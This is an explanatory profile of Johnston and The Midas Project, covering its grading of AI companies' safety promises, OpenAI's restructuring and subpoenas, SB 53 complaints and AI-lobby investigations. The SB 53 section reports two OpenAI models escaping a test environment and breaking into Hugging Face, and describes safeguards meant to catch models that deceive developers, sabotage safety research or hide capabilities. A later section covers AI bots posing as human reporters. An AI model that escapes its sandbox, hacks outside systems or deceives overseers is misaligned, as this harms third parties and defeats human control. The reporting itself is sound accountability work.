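By the end of 2024, Johnston had achieved little by asking companies to write safety policies. Over the next two years he worked mostly on companies that already had a policy or had promised one, checking whether they had kept their word and publishing what he found. His findings increasingly concerned matters officials could act on. A group with one employee could do this work without first recruiting many activists.

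### Grading the Seoul promises

The sixteen companies that had promised safety policies at the Seoul summit had until 10 February 2025 to publish them. On that day Johnston launched the Seoul Tracker, a website that grades each company on five components of the promise. He asked EA Forum readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where he had evidence, on how companies applied them.

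Nine days later, The Midas Project said in a press release (EIN Presswire, 2025) that most of the companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Johnston wrote that both compliance and quality were "much worse than I would have hoped".

Johnston doubted two common arguments for voluntary policies. The first is that companies will compete on safety to win staff and public trust, but he saw little urgency or rigour. The second is that companies can experiment with safety practices and governments can later write the best ones into law. Johnston thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, so legislators would learn little from comparing them.

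Some of the vagueness was in the disclaimers. Meta promised protection against hackers only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston replied that with that disclaimer, a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asked. Google wrote that it might follow its own protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston didn't think the Seoul promise allowed this exception, though he would have accepted the policy if Google had clearly labelled it as non-binding.

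Google's disclaimer is easier to defend than Meta's, because guarding one company's models does less good if a rival's equally dangerous models are easy to steal. Johnston had also argued in 2024 that competition forced even careful companies to cut corners. But a promise that lapses when competitors do worse is unlikely to get companies competing to be safer.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

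In 2025, Johnston set up an online form that let people write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already investigating the conversion. He reasoned that they were elected, had a duty to protect the public interest, and seldom heard from ordinary people. He had looked for earlier grassroots campaigns aimed at attorneys general and found almost none. He did not expect them to block the conversion, but thought scrutiny might significantly change its terms.

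His largest project on the subject was *The OpenAI Files* (2025), which The Midas Project published on 18 June with the Tech Oversight Project, another US watchdog. Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to The Verge's story *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*. *The OpenAI Files* was more than 50 pages long and covered OpenAI's restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest.

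The main finding on the restructuring was that OpenAI planned to remove the cap that had limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Under the cap, someone who invested $10 million could have made at most $1 billion, with any excess going to humanity through the nonprofit. OpenAI had said the nonprofit would keep control, but the report argued that the nonprofit's board might lose some of the authority it needed to enforce the mission. Investors had made their funding conditional on changes of this kind.

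On safety, the report drew on former employees' accounts of broken commitments and rushed launches. It also quoted a journalist's description of the agreement OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose shares that were probably worth millions of dollars.

Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) counts over 200 sources in the Files. Much of the material was already public, so readers could check it, but the Files are a collection of concerns and make little attempt to present OpenAI's side.

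In the same release, Johnston said OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave it a fiduciary duty to humanity, meaning a legal obligation to act in everyone's interest, and that the restructuring might deprive each person of "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled". The letters went to attorneys general, who can enforce a charity's duties under US law, whereas individual members of the public usually can't.

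The Midas Project also organised a joint open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about its plans. More than 10,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees.

In October 2025 the two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, with conditions. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, says that the deal left the nonprofit in control of the new corporation and required it to add one director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. After that appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Johnston's forecast was about right. But the attorneys general had begun investigating before his letter campaign, and many other groups were also pressing them, so there is no good way to tell how much he contributed.

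### The subpoenas

On 19 August 2025, while Johnston was travelling in California, a man hired to deliver legal papers went to his home. OpenAI's lawyers then emailed two 15-page subpoenas, one to The Midas Project and one to Johnston personally. They were part of Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The Verge reported that the documents suggested The Midas Project was working on Musk's behalf.

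OpenAI asked who had funded the group, when, and how much each donor had given. It also asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, including, according to The Decoder, the group's communications with journalists. Johnston later said in an interview, which Landymore covered for the technology site Futurism, that OpenAI had asked about every former employee the group had spoken to. Some of those conversations were confidential, and the group also held private information about people who had signed the open letter.

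Johnston told The Verge that he had expected to hear from OpenAI's lawyers but found the breadth of the demands "egregious". He said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he was funding the group, whose tax return showed that it brought in less than $75,000 in 2024.

The tax return rules out a large gift from Musk in 2024, but not in 2025, when the group published its report *The OpenAI Files*. The evidence for 2025 is the report's statement that its authors had received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI could reasonably have asked Johnston to confirm that under oath without asking for the names of all his donors.

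Johnston found a lawyer and discussed the requests with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered them unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. After seeing how much OpenAI was asking for, a judge in the case had also said that the court was reconsidering the permission it had given the company to gather some kinds of evidence. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over the full set of documents. He doesn't appear to have said publicly how the matter ended.

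He also tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. This account rests on Johnston's word. If true, the lack of insurance would be a serious problem for a group that publishes accusations against rich companies, since defending one defamation suit could cost more than it raises in a year.

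Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas after Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, wrote about receiving one. Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against Musk and that Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. The other groups had also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest.

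That explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but not why it needed a list of every donor or the group's messages to reporters. The same reasoning would also justify a subpoena to almost any critic of the restructuring, and at least seven nonprofits reported receiving one. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that he had trouble seeing how Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit, and called this treatment of nonprofits "really oppressive".

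The subpoenas also harmed OpenAI by drawing criticism from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Johnston had long seen staff discontent as one of the pressures that can make a company change course. But Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, thought the controversy distracted people from the restructuring.

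Johnston discussed the subpoenas in his November 2025 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. According to the show notes, he also thinks transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety "remain elusive". If nobody can yet show that a powerful model is safe, outsiders have to judge a developer largely by what it reveals about its precautions.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

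California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of the promises Johnston had been monitoring into legal duties. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also bars them from making misleading statements about whether they are following the plan.

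In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released days earlier. OpenAI was treating the model as its first with "High" ability in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for such models, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

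OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the model's safety report. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

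The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defence. It said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Johnston said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

The low floor also makes the allegation hard to prove. OpenAI might escape a penalty if a court accepted that the wording of its promise was ambiguous. Johnston had worried about vague policies since 2023, and the vagueness could now serve as a legal defence. Fines could run to millions of dollars, but even $10 million would be about 0.003% of the $300 billion at which *The OpenAI Files* valued the company. OpenAI probably had more to fear from being the first company found to have broken the law.

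The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked Johnston whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework. But he added that the framework refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough.

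He then addressed OpenAI's February defence, saying that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in clearly had long-range autonomy and asking "where are the safeguards now". It was a good question about the new models, which had worked on their own for days. But their autonomy does not prove that the much earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, so the February dispute remains open. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said its upcoming Astra model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

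The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because it depends mostly on whether a document exists.

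When Nolan asked about the first allegation in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Investigating the AI lobby

Johnston also began investigating how the industry tries to influence politics, and published his findings in Model Republic, The Midas Project's newsletter. His main subject was Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Super PACs are US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Johnston put Leading the Future's funds at $125 million, mostly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

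In April 2026 Calvin forwarded Johnston an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and offered only a written interview. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston described running the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written.

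The site's public code gave Johnston better evidence than detectors, which can be wrong. It included a button for generating a draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Timestamps showed that the whole editorial review typically took 44 seconds. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site had published them anyway.

The evidence of who funded the site was weaker. Johnston linked it to Patrick Hynes, president of a Republican public relations firm, partly because Hynes had shared its articles on social media and its coverage matched his clients' interests. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. From this, Johnston concluded that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. He did not document a payment, and his phrase does not distinguish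 OpenAI from a political group that its president funded.

Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". The Tech Oversight Project (2026) stated as fact, without Johnston's hedging, that the super PAC Leading the Future was behind the site. OpenAI and the super PAC later distanced themselves from the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) suggested they might be telling the truth, because political money passes through so many separate firms that those at the top can avoid knowing what those at the bottom do.

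One reader admired the investigation but doubted that it had uncovered a grand plot. The reader thought someone unprincipled and ignorant about journalism had probably built the site. The reader also complained that Model Republic's own "about" page did not name an author. Johnston had signed the article, but forum users had made a similar complaint about The Midas Project's website in 2024.

Johnston wrote that the same political network had also targeted him personally, through an anonymous Twitter account that used AI-generated posts to imitate grassroots opposition. On 9 June he discussed the industry's lobbying with Wright. The topics included Build American AI (Leading the Future's nonprofit arm), efforts to stir up alarm about China, and whether OpenAI was "an innocent bystander".

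Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million in total. In October, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that, following an intense backlash, Brockman would not give the full amount. Johnston was one of many critics, and it is unclear whether his work affected the decision.

### The group's size and funding

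Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee when the subpoenas arrived, and The Verge still described him that way in October 2025. Tom's Hardware called him executive director in its report on the Acutus investigation. The group does not appear to have published a staff list or budget for 2026, so the latest public figure is its 2024 income of less than $75,000. The group says it relies on public donations and that most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers.

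The Midas Project's largest known institutional grant is still the $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. The group rules out direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. It also says on its page on the donation site Every.org that it may refuse any gift that could reasonably compromise its independence or appear to.

The rule on company money does not mention investors. Jaan Tallinn, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund advises, led an early funding round for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The grant was small and the rule allows it, but someone who shared OpenAI's suspicions about competitors could cite it as evidence. Publishing a list of large donors would help address such suspicions, although Johnston has reason to fear that companies would use the list against those donors.
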